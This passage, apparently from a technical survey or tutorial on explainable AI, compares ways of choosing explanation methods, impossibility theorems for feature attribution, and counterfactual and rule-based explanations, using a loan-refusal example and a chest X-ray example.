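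Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, want to spare users from having to choose a method. They describe a person's uncertainty as a combination of the input, the output and the gap in the person's understanding. Only some methods can fill a given gap, and the "selection problem" occurs when the chosen method isn't one of them. For the refused applicant, the input is the application, the output is the refusal, and the gap is not knowing what would get the loan. A counterfactual or a similar approved case could fill that gap. If the lender's website offers only a SHAP chart, the applicant has the selection problem without having chosen a method.

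In their proposed system, the user types a question, and a language model identifies its type and calls the corresponding method. They illustrate this with four explanation methods for medical images, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, but haven't tested it with users. They also acknowledge that a typed question may not express what the person wants to know. Someone who asks "Why was I refused?" might plan to reapply or might suspect discrimination, and the system would have to ask which before choosing a method.

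### The refused loan and a chest X-ray

Two cases show how far the tools agree. In the first, the refused applicant asks, "What would get me approved?" In the second, a radiologist has to confirm or reject an image network's label of "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray. The radiologist wants to know whether the network responded to the lungs or to something irrelevant, like the printed word "portable" that misled the model Rudin described.

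| Tool | Refused applicant | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 tree | CEM, but SHAP and counterfactuals are on the same branch | A version of CEM for images, or saliency maps; ProtoDash if the user chooses "samples" |
| eXplego | Counterfactual explanation | No answer, because the data isn't a table |
| PnPXAI | Probably attribution methods that work with tables | Attribution methods that work with image networks |
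| Košice tool | The best-scoring candidate; in its credit example, SHAP or LIME | The best-scoring candidate; in its own image example, LIME |

eXplego gives the most useful answer for the applicant, through an easy-to-follow series of choices: specific prediction, features, changing the values, categorical decision, different decision. The answer is still incomplete because the lender has to add the applicant's six-month deadline and choose a method that can handle that constraint.

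The attribution methods from PnPXAI or the Košice tool would not answer the applicant's question. PnPXAI is designed to check which methods are compatible with the model, and the Košice tool is designed to compare the candidates it is given, so the lender must decide that the applicant needs a counterfactual before using either tool.

The choice at the last node of IBM's tree matters a lot for the radiologist. Arya and colleagues suggest that a doctor may benefit from seeing similar cases with the same diagnosis, which would lead to "samples". Those cases would help a radiologist who wondered whether the patient's lungs looked like other cases of pneumonia. But they wouldn't reveal that the network had relied on the word "portable", because they could look convincing whatever the network had used. A saliency map could highlight the word. The image version of CEM uses meaningful attributes,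 so the hospital would first have to define some for chest X-rays.

PnPXAI also leads to saliency maps, which happen to suit this question. It would automatically select them even for a radiologist who wanted to see similar cases.

The Košice tool could compare several kinds of saliency map, but the hospital would need ratings from its own radiologists. In the tool's image example, 70 people aged 18 to 22 rated explanations of a model that detects hateful memes. LIME ranked above SHAP and Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, under all ten formulas, but this doesn't show what a radiologist would find useful. The example also illustrates Speith's complaint about labels, because the researchers filtered for model-agnostic methods but included Grad-CAM, which their own paper lists as model-specific.

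### How to test whether a tree chooses well

The simplest test is whether different people reach the same answer. A lender could give ten data scientists the applicant's specification and ask each to work through eXplego separately. If half chose "observing" and half "changing", the recommendation would depend on who used the tool. Agreement alone wouldn't prove the answer right, because all ten could make the same mistake.

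Comparing a tree's answers with experts' choices is also weak evidence, since so many people choose methods because they are popular or easy to install. A better test is whether readers do their tasks better with the explanations that the tree selects. Vlases and Morrison suggest comparing their system with one that simply shows users the available methods. It would be worth adding a group in which everyone gets the same explanation, because that is the cheapest alternative to choosing. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

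| What readers receive | Applicants who pick a change that works | Officers who find an error in the file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions for everyone | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Counterfactuals for everyone | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| The tree's choice for each | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Here the tree is worth using because different explanations suit different readers. If counterfactuals had helped 80 per cent of applicants and 75 per cent of officers, the lender could have given them to everyone, and even a perfect tree would have added nothing. An experiment with only one kind of reader can't distinguish these situations. The test should also include cases that the tree's designers didn't have in mind. It should count the cases in which the tree gives no answer, as happens with eXplego and the X-ray.

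The chatbot study by Xuan and colleagues comes closest to such an experiment, but it had only one scenario and three explanations, while eXplego covers 13 methods.

Until someone runs the larger experiment, a lender can rely on these tools more to rule out methods than to pick one. PnPXAI's table can show that a method won't run on a given model, and eXplego's questions can show that SHAP and counterfactuals answer different things. The lender should then test two or three candidates and record the answers that led to each, so that it can change them if a test goes badly.

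## Choosing among feature attribution methods, and the proofs that none is best

A shortlist for the loan officer or the model validator will often be made up of several feature attribution methods. These methods can give the features very different scores for the same decision, even when the model is the lending formula and no method makes an error.

| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Years employed |
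|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 20 | −18 | 4 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average applicant | −5 | −6 | −6 |

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each feature rises, which for this formula is the feature's weight. Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the applicant's value for the feature, so it returns the three terms of the sum 20 − 18 + 4. Employment has the largest attribution in the first row and the smallest in the second. Income gets +20 in the second row and −5 in the third. A lender that doesn't know what each method measures could tell the same applicant that income helped or that it hurt.

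### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular attribution methods all imitate the black box with a simple model around one input. Each method finds

**the g in G with the smallest average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), for ξ drawn from Z**

Here f is the black box, x₀ is the input to explain, and G is a set of simple models, in practice weighted sums. Z is the neighbourhood, a rule for making altered copies of x₀, and ξ is one random alteration. The loss ℓ measures how much the simple model g disagrees with f on the altered copy. The weights of the best g are the attributions.

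The eight methods differ only in their neighbourhood and their loss.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise to every feature | The black box's rates of change |
| SmoothGrad | Adds moderate random noise to every feature | Rates of change |
| C-LIME | Adds the same kind of noise as SmoothGrad | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Shrinks the whole input very slightly towards zero | Rates of change |
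| Integrated Gradients | Shrinks the whole input by every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent | Rates of change |
| LIME | Sets some features to zero, and counts copies near the original more | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets some features to zero, with weights from Shapley's formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | The change in output |

The zeros are a simplification, since Integrated Gradients can start from any baseline and SHAP software usually replaces removed features with values from other cases in the data. Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, don't fit the scheme.

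The common formula explains much of the disagreement between methods. SmoothGrad approximates the model on applicants slightly different from the one being explained, while occlusion approximates it on applicants with a feature removed entirely. The two methods should be expected to agree only if the model behaves the same way on both sets of applicants.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood when the simple models can't reproduce the black box. Let d be the largest error made anywhere by the best possible simple model. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

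To construct the bad neighbourhood, the proof first finds the input, among all possible inputs, where the explanation is most wrong. The new neighbourhood consists of the points on the straight line from x₀ to that input, including the input itself. The explanation's error there is at least d, because even the best simple model has an error of d somewhere.

Suppose the black box is f(x) = x², with x between −1 and 1, and the simple models are straight lines. The best line is flat at 0.5, and it misses by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle. An explanation at x = 0.4 would use the line 0.8x − 0.16, which touches the curve there. At x = 0.5 this line gives 0.24, close to the true output of 0.25, but at x = −1 it gives −0.96 when the true output is 1.

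A local explanation can still be useful despite the theorem, because the bad neighbourhood could consist of applicants who look nothing like the one asking, and nobody would expect the explanation to cover them. If the black box is itself a weighted sum, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem does rule out searching for the best method before specifying which changes to the input matter.

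### Recovering a model that is already simple

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods with a sanity check called model recovery. If the black box belongs to the set of simple models, the explanation should return that same model.

For f = 2a + 0.1b at a = 1 and b = 50, the gradient gives 2 and 0.1, the model's weights, so it passes. Gradient × input gives 2 and 5, so it fails and also reverses the order of the features. In an experiment with linear regression on World Health Organization life expectancy data, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights for 100 test cases. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input returned the weights multiplied by the inputs.

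Their advice follows from this check and depends on the type of data:

- **Continuous features**, such as income: use the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients that leaves out the multiplication by the input.
- **Binary features**, such as whether the applicant owns a home: use LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, because there is no such thing as a slightly larger "yes".
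- **Discrete features with several values**, such as the number of dependants: none of the eight is suitable, so design a method whose alterations step through the possible values.

The last item matters because switching a feature on and off doesn't show how the model treats the values in between. For example, a model could treat applicants with no dependants and those with three alike, but penalise those with one or two. A method that compares only zero with three would find no effect.

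The paper's advice for continuous features needs more caveats. Gradients depend on units. If the lender recorded income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the weight of 0.5 would become 0.0005 and income would seem irrelevant, although every applicant's score would stay the same. Gradient × input doesn't have this problem. Gradients are also useless for a model built from decision trees, because its output is flat between jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. C-LIME can still work there if its noise is large enough to reach the jumps.

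Methods that report the effect of increasing a feature by one unit also score better on the check. But the loan officer wants to know which facts put this applicant behind others, and an attribution that answers this must also depend on the applicant's own values.

### The noise in the test decides the winner

A common way to compare attribution methods is to disturb the features that each method ranks as unimportant and measure how much the model's output changes. The best method is the one with the smallest change. Han and colleagues ran this test on a neural network for the life expectancy data, using 100 test cases. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The pattern held for other models, for credit data, and when they disturbed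 the most important features instead of the least important.

The formula 2a + 0.1b shows why. At a = 1 and b = 50, the gradient ranks b as less important, and gradient × input ranks a as less important. Each method does better on the test that uses its own kind of alteration. Gradient × input does better when the test replaces an input with zero, which changes the output by 5 for b and by 2 for a. The gradient does better when the test adds 1 to an input, which changes the output by 0.1 for b and by 2 for a.

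The lender should therefore give little weight to a vendor's chart in which one method beats the others on "faithfulness" until it knows how the vendor changed the inputs. The lender should test with changes like those its readers care about, such as a few thousand pounds more income, and avoid zeros that no applicant would have.

### Choosing the baseline and the neighbourhood

After choosing a method, the lender must choose its settings, which can matter as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state those assumptions. The baseline and the neighbourhood are two of them.

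Changing the baseline reordered the reasons in the American refusal notice, and it can also change their signs. With a baseline of zero for every feature, Integrated Gradients gives the refused applicant +20 for income, −18 for debt ratio and +4 for employment. That baseline describes someone with no income, no debts and no job, so the applicant's income and work history count as strengths. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect in a neural network for a simplified model of the atmosphere. With the same network and method, a new baseline gave a different picture of which variables mattered. The paper treats both pictures as correct answers to different questions.

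*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends that Integrated Gradients start from a baseline that resembles real data and lies on the decision boundary. For the lender, that could be an applicant with an income of 47, a debt ratio of 35 and 2.75 years of employment, who scores exactly 15. The refused applicant's attributions become −3.5, −4 and −1.5. They add up to −9, the applicant's shortfall in points, so this baseline fixes one fault of attributions measured from the average.

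It doesn't settle the matter, because many applicants score exactly 15. One of them has an income of 58 and otherwise matches the refused applicant, so using that person as the baseline would attribute all 9 points to income. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several ways to depend less on a single baseline, such as averaging over many cases from the data or giving more weight to the suitable ones. The lender could average over past applicants who only just passed, but someone would still have to decide who belongs in that group.

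SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in the features left out of a combination. Filling them with random values from other applicants can create the impossible combinations mentioned earlier. Using only values that fit the features already in place can instead give points to a feature that the model never uses. If the lender's model ignores age, an applicant's age of 25 still suggests a short work history and therefore a lower score, so age can get part of the blame. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that neither option, nor a third based on knowledge of causes, is more widely applicable than the others. A validator who wants to know what the model uses should generally prefer random filling and watch for impossible combinations.

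The choice of neighbourhood needs as much thought. The earlier version of the formula deducts 4 points from anyone with an income below 45 and a debt ratio above 40. At the applicant's income of 40, a tiny rise adds 0.5 points per thousand, a rate that doesn't reflect the penalty. A rise to 46 removes the penalty and adds 7 points, or about 1.2 per thousand. A rise to 60 adds 14 points, or 0.7 per thousand. All three rates are correct, but the second is the useful one for a reader considering a raise of £6,000. A method that adds noise should therefore add enough to cover changes of that size.

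### What a complete and linear method cannot guarantee

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, a good method might still fail only far from the applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, that methods can fail even near the applicant. This result applies to SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that shares two particular properties with them.

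The first property is completeness:

**sum of the attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline**

For the refused applicant, this is −17 = 6 − 23. The second property is linearity. If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and completeness is in effect one of the three that Lundberg and Lee used to single out Shapley values.

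Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "raises" and "lowers", in which the applicant sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting "raises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when "lowers" is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the applicant's way of deciding does worst.

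Specificity and sensitivity add up to 1 both for someone who tosses a coin (0.5 and 0.5) and for someone who always answers "lowers" (0 and 1). The theorem states that no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the applicant is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes models that behave in either way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but weighted sums don't, because changing a feature by a given amount always has the same effect on a weighted sum.

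The proof works by finding two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour. For example, two lenders might score people on income alone. Both give 6 points for an income of 40, and both give applicants 23 points on average. Between 35 and 45, the first lender's score rises with income and the second's falls. The second lender can always bring its average to 23 by adjusting its scores for people with much higher or lower incomes. Completeness requires the attribution to be 6 − 23 = −17 for both lenders, so the applicant can't use it to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues show that infinitely many such pairs exist for any attribution and any two behaviours.

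An attribution can mislead even for a model as simple as f(x) = x². If the baseline is a uniform distribution over the values from −1 to 1, the average output is 1/3. Since there is only one feature, every complete method must give it an attribution of x² − 1/3.

| x | Attribution | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.8 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 1.15 |

At x = 0.4 the attribution is negative, even though raising x raises the output. At x = 0.577 the attribution is zero because the output is average there. This looks as if x had no effect, but the output is changing quickly at that point.

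Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The same caution applies to spurious features, which a model should ignore. If a SHAP map of the chest X-ray gives the word "portable" a score of zero, the radiologist can't conclude that the network ignored it.

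A worst-case result could be harmless if bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random. For the baselines they consider, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

### Experiments with real data

SHAP might still work on the networks people train, because those may differ from the theorem's counterexamples. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks from different random starts on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three sets of small images. They then picked 20 test cases per dataset.

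For each case they moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in both directions and recorded the network's output. This showed whether raising or lowering the feature led to a higher output, which an applicant seeking recourse would want to know. It also showed whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, a basic step in finding spurious features. They then checked how well the attributions predicted both results.

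SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the comparisons. For Integrated Gradients, using each feature's minimum as the baseline generally worked better than using zeros, though both were often close to guessing. On some of the tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses random noise did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

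The tabular results are more damaging because people often use SHAP to answer the questions that were tested. The image results are harder to interpret. The researchers treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten pixels at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at whole regions of a saliency map. SHAP's image software also blocks out groups of pixels, so it wasn't built to provide the detail that a test of single pixels requires.

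### What the theorems leave standing

For a linear model, the attributions from all these methods contain the right information, provided the reader knows the baseline. The refused applicant has a below-average income and an attribution of −5, so in a weighted sum, more income must help. The theorem doesn't apply because the lender has ruled out all nonlinear models.

A lender can get some of the same benefit with a more complex model by training it so that the score never falls as income rises. The applicant then knows from the lender's promise that a higher income won't lower the score, and the attribution adds nothing to that knowledge.

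Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a small enough change from one that doesn't, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes. How small the change must be depends on the model, though, and it may be smaller than any change an applicant would make.

For larger changes, they recommend querying the model directly. The lender can run the application with incomes of 41, 42 and so on, and will find on the 18th run that 58 is the first to lead to approval. This works for any black box that the lender can run, provided the output can't jump up and down between the tested values. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, the lender can find any effect of a given size with enough runs. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, about 20,000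 runs are enough to detect a 1 per cent change in output with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

Attributions also remain valid as a division of the output. No theorem contradicts the claim that income accounts for 5 of this applicant's 17 points, so the scores are still suitable for the loan officer's checks and for a list of principal reasons. Problems arise when the applicant reads that list as advice.

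In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often such lists would help. They trained models on three public credit datasets and wrote each rejected person a refusal notice naming the four features with the highest scores. With a logistic regression on one set of home-loan applications, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP notices and 92.7 per cent of the LIME notices contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

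Not all of that is due to the methods. Of the people refused, 22.2 per cent could do nothing to get approved, and another 36.8 per cent would have had to change at least two features at once. Changing one feature was enough for the remaining 41 per cent. SHAP identified such a feature for just over half of that group, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Bilodeau's theorem can't be the reason, because logistic regression is built on a weighted sum. As with the lending formula, the scores don't reflect the approval threshold or whether a person can change a feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, improved SHAP's results only a little.

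Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of its possible changes that would lead to approval. If the refused applicant's income could rise to any whole number of thousands from 41 to 60, three of the 20 values would lead to approval, so income would score 15 per cent. Because the score comes from running the model, a feature whose possible changes never lead to approval scores zero. But the score depends on which changes the lender considers possible. If incomes up to 100 were allowed, 43 of the 60 values would lead to approval, and the score would be about 72 per cent, which is far too encouraging for most people earning £40,000.

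### Replies to the impossibility results

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the properties themselves and argue that completeness is too restrictive. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, any method with completeness, linearity and a zero score for irrelevant features gives almost the same result, the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In the basic version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its current value and the others vary. This method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but an average output doesn't show which way the output would move, so it wouldn't help the applicant either.

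Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, address a different set of counterexamples, in which SHAP gives misleading scores. They attribute these scores to the way SHAP applies Shapley's idea to a model and propose a new definition, so they see no need to give up Shapley values.

A more practical reply is that imperfect methods can still be useful. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* points out that SHAP values plotted for many cases reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. This is a good answer for the validator. For f(x) = x², the attribution is −0.17 at 0.4 and −0.08 at 0.5, so a plot over many values of x would show the output rising even where the scores are negative. But the theorem concerns someone who sees the attribution for only one case, as an applicant does. The post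 also acknowledges that such plots are harder to read when features interact, and its other evidence is the author's own experience.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends these negative results. It calls an explanation informative if the models that could have produced both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that could have produced the prediction alone. A set's complexity is measured by how well its models can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree's depth is limited. The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, even though the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to it for very small changes to the input. It is informative if the model's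 slope and curvature are limited.

Counterfactuals are also uninformative about arbitrary smooth functions, but this matters less to an applicant than to an auditor, who needs to know about the model as a whole. An applicant who learns that an income of £58,000 would have been enough has a true and useful fact, even if it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the model.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish facts about the model, such as the depth of its trees, or state the region in which an explanation holds. The lender with the 4-point penalty could state that its weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 2 hold exactly as long as income stays below 45 and the debt ratio above 40. This one extra sentence would stop the applicant from using the weights where the penalty disappears.

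### From the question to the method

These results suggest the following starting points for one fixed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on rankings of correlated features when a lender retrains its model, so a ranking also needs a stability check.

| Question | Where to start | What to state with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts put this applicant behind a typical or just-approved one? | SHAP, or Integrated Gradients for a neural network | The baseline |
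| How fast does the score change with each feature at this point? | Gradient, if the model is smooth | The units |
| How does the score respond to moderate changes? | SmoothGrad or C-LIME, with noise of that size | The size of the changes |
| Which of several yes-or-no features does the output depend on? | LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion | What replaces a removed feature |
| Does the model respond to this feature at all? | Repeated runs with different values of the feature | The values tried |
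| Would this particular change get the loan? | One run on the changed application | The change, and what stays the same |

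## Choosing a counterfactual, rule-based or example-based method

Counterfactual methods search for a change that would get the applicant the loan, whereas a single run of the model only tests a change that someone has already proposed. Rule-based methods search for conditions that go with a refusal, and example-based methods search for past cases worth showing. The results depend on settings that the applicant never sees, such as how the software measures distance.

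### The smallest change depends on the distance measure

A standard counterfactual method solves this problem:

**find the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which the model approves x′**

Here x is the refused application, x′ is a changed version of it, and d is a distance. Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty added to the distance, λ × (model's output for x′ − target)². The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. This works well when the software can calculate gradients. For other models, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) suggests methods such as growing spheres, which tries random points farther and farther from x until the output changes.

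Suppose the search has found two candidates. The first raises the applicant's income by 18 thousand. The second raises it by 8 thousand and lowers the debt ratio by 12.5 points, which adds 4 + 5 = 9 points to the score. Both candidates score exactly 15. The table compares them using the earlier deviations of 12 thousand for income and 10 points for the debt ratio.

| Distance measure | Income up 18 | Income up 8, debt ratio down 12.5 | Closer |
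|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 1 | 2 | Income alone |
| Sum of scaled changes | 1.5 | 1.92 | Income alone |
| Sum of squared scaled changes | 2.25 | 2.01 | Mixed change |
| Largest scaled change | 1.5 | 1.25 | Mixed change |

With the plain sum, the closest application gets all 9 points from income, because one unit of distance adds 6 points there and only 4 for either of the other features. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, so the closest application by that measure changes all three features a little: about £9,500 more income, a debt ratio 5.3 points lower and another year of employment. Wachter and colleagues saw the same pattern in their law school data, where the search changed students' grade averages as well as their exam scores when it used squared distances, but left all five grade averages unchanged when it used the plain sum.

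Advice is easier to follow when it changes few features, a property known as sparsity. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* repeats a rule of thumb of at most two changes. But a method that only counts changes, as *PACE* (2026) does, treats an £18,000 rise and a £500,000 rise as equally small. *GeCo* (2021) avoids this by combining the number of changes, their average size and the size of the largest change.

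None of these measures is a reliable guide to what people like. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven standard metrics. Across all the explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with ratings of overall quality, and the correlation was weak (0.31). That metric measures whether the changed case lies closer to real cases with the new outcome than to cases with any other. People seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, but fuller explanations for obesity.

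People differ in what they find hard to change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to imagine that a lender had refused them credit. In a first interview, each person chose one suggestion from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to estimate weights for how hard that person found each kind of change. In a second, participants chose between a suggestion that was closer by the ordinary measure and one that was closer by their own weights. They picked the personalised one 80.2 per cent of the time. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the researchers had used one set of weights for everybody, and participants chose the suggestions it favoured only 36 per cent of the time. This suggests that a lender who guesses what people find difficult can do worse than one who uses no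 weights at all.

If the refused applicant finds income twice as hard to change as anything else, the £18,000 rise has a distance of 3 and the mixed change has a distance of 2.58. Lowering the debt ratio alone is the closest of the three, at 2.25.

The interviews also showed that people have limits on what they can change. One participant couldn't imagine raising their income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. For the refused applicant, that limit would be £48,000, which rules out the £18,000 rise and only just allows the mixed change. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a real lender can ask applicants for such limits and build them into the search. Asking for limits on the application form seems better than interviewing people for an hour about weights, particularly since the study's participants were imagining the refusal and came largely from student mailing lists and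 personal contacts.

### Changes nobody can make

A counterfactual can be very close to the original case and still describe something that couldn't exist. Wachter and colleagues give the example of images, where changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer while moving the image slightly outside the range of real photographs. They consider it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as for it to be close. Liedeker and colleagues used a rough check of plausibility, measuring the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data.

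Plausible advice may still be useless to the person who gets it. For example, many borrowers are ten years younger than the applicant, but the applicant can't get younger. To make advice actionable, the lender has to specify in the software which features are fixed, which can change in only one direction, and how much the others can change.

Changing one feature can also change another. Suppose the lender counts years with the current employer. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £58,000 starts again at zero years and scores 29 − 18 + 0 = 11, so the lender refuses them again. Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model is very hard to build, and that someone checking a file for errors doesn't need one. This is reasonable for the loan officer, since correcting a mistyped income doesn't change how long the applicant has been in the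 job, but it is a weak defence for an applicant who is about to resign.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that strict limits can leave no answer at all. If the applicant has six months and can't get the debt ratio below 35, the best possible score is 20 − 14 + 5 = 11. The lender should then tell the applicant that nothing within six months would be enough, and show what a longer period would allow. Loosening the limits without telling the applicant, just to get a result, would be worse than giving no advice.

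More often there are too many answers. With the deviations used here, changing only the debt ratio and changing only employment are both at a distance of exactly 2.25, so a method that returns one answer would need a way to break the tie. Asking for the three closest answers doesn't help much, because they are likely to be near copies. For example, one might suggest an income of 58, and another an income of 57 with a debt ratio of 43.75. Methods that return a set therefore also reward diversity, which *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) measures by the distances between the suggestions. The lender should apply the applicant's limits first, because an absurd suggestion is very different from the sensible ones and would raise the diversity score.

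### Advice that fails after retraining

The closest counterfactual lies on the approval threshold, so a small change to the model can make it invalid. Suppose the lender retrains the model while the applicant is working towards £58,000, and the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.48. When the applicant returns earning £58,000, they score 13.84, below the 15 needed for approval. With an income of £64,000 they would still have been approved, with a score of 16.72, but they would have had to earn another £6,000 a year.

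Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals. They then changed every network in eight ways, such as retraining it on a resampled dataset or giving it a new architecture, with 25 versions of each type of change. On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, the counterfactuals from Wachter's method still worked in only 52.1 per cent of cases.

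RobX, a method designed for robustness, did far better. It tests small random variations of each suggestion and moves unstable suggestions towards a nearby training case that the model approves by a wide margin. All of its suggestions remained valid on the credit data, but they required more than twice as much change (an average distance of 0.96, compared with 0.44).

A robustness guarantee covers only the kind of model change it was designed for. APΔS, for example, protects against small shifts in a network's weights. On breast cancer data, 94 per cent of its suggestions remained valid after such shifts, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from a new random start. On the credit data, 94.7 per cent remained valid overall, and its suggestions were closer to the original inputs than those from Wachter's method. The lender should therefore test candidate methods against the kinds of update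 it makes itself, perhaps by replaying last year's.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) raise another objection to robust advice in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They argue that it pushes people towards the parts of the data where approvals are most common, which tend to reflect the majority's circumstances. In their experiments on 38 datasets, groups generally differed more in how much people had to change when the advice was more robust.

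They want the lender to share the burden. When it retrains, it can fit several equally accurate models and deploy the one under which the most past suggestions still work. If a suggestion has a 60 per cent chance of working under one randomly chosen model, the chance that it will work under at least one of three is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 per cent. That calculation is for a single applicant, though, and the lender has to pick one model for everybody. Ganesh and colleagues found that choosing among models helped in practice but couldn't always keep every suggestion valid. A lender could also promise to approve anyone who makes the stated change within six months, provided nothing else in the file gets worse. This sacrifices some accuracy but puts the risk of retraining on the lender, which decides whether to retrain.

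A range can be more useful than a single point. From "an income of £58,000 or more", the applicant learns that £60,000 is fine too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) reports an experiment in which ranges improved understanding more than single points did. The lender has to check that every income in the range leads to approval, because a black box could approve at £58,000 and refuse at £70,000. Ranges can also cover several features, as in "anyone with an income of at least £48,000, a debt ratio of at most 32.5 and at least 2 years of employment gets the loan".

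### Precision against coverage in a rule

That last statement is already a rule for approval. The anchors method instead starts from the refusal and searches for conditions that make it nearly certain. Rules with higher precision (how often they hold) tend to have lower coverage (how many applicants they apply to), as these invented figures for 1,000 applicants illustrate.

| Conditions for "refused" | People covered | Refused | Precision | Coverage |
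|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most 45, debt ratio at least 40, employment at most 3 | 120 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| Debt ratio at least 40, employment at most 3 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 20% |
| Employment at most 3 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 40% |

Dropping the income condition brings in 80 more people, 30 of whom get the loan. One of the approved applicants could have an income of 80, a debt ratio of 40 and 3 years of employment, and would score 40 − 16 + 6 = 30, twice what the lender requires. Someone like this who read the shorter rule would probably not apply.

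The method resolves this conflict by fixing the precision first and then looking for the rule with the most coverage, as *MAnchors* (2025) explains. The lender gets the first rule in the table at 95 per cent precision and the second at 80 per cent, so the threshold is worth choosing carefully rather than leaving at the software's default.

For a black box, the software can only estimate precision from samples. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the anchors method that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. If a rule holds in 97 per cent of samples, the lender needs about 3,700 samples to be 95 per cent confident that the rule's precision is above 95 per cent. At three seconds per model run, checking one rule takes about three hours. Later versions sample more efficiently by concentrating on the rules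 that are hardest to tell apart.

The estimate also depends on where the samples come from. If the software draws incomes only between £35,000 and £49,000, the two-condition rule looks perfect, since the highest possible score is 24.5 − 16 + 6 = 14.5. The person earning £80,000 never appears in the sample. A lender that publishes a rule should say which applicants it tested the rule on.

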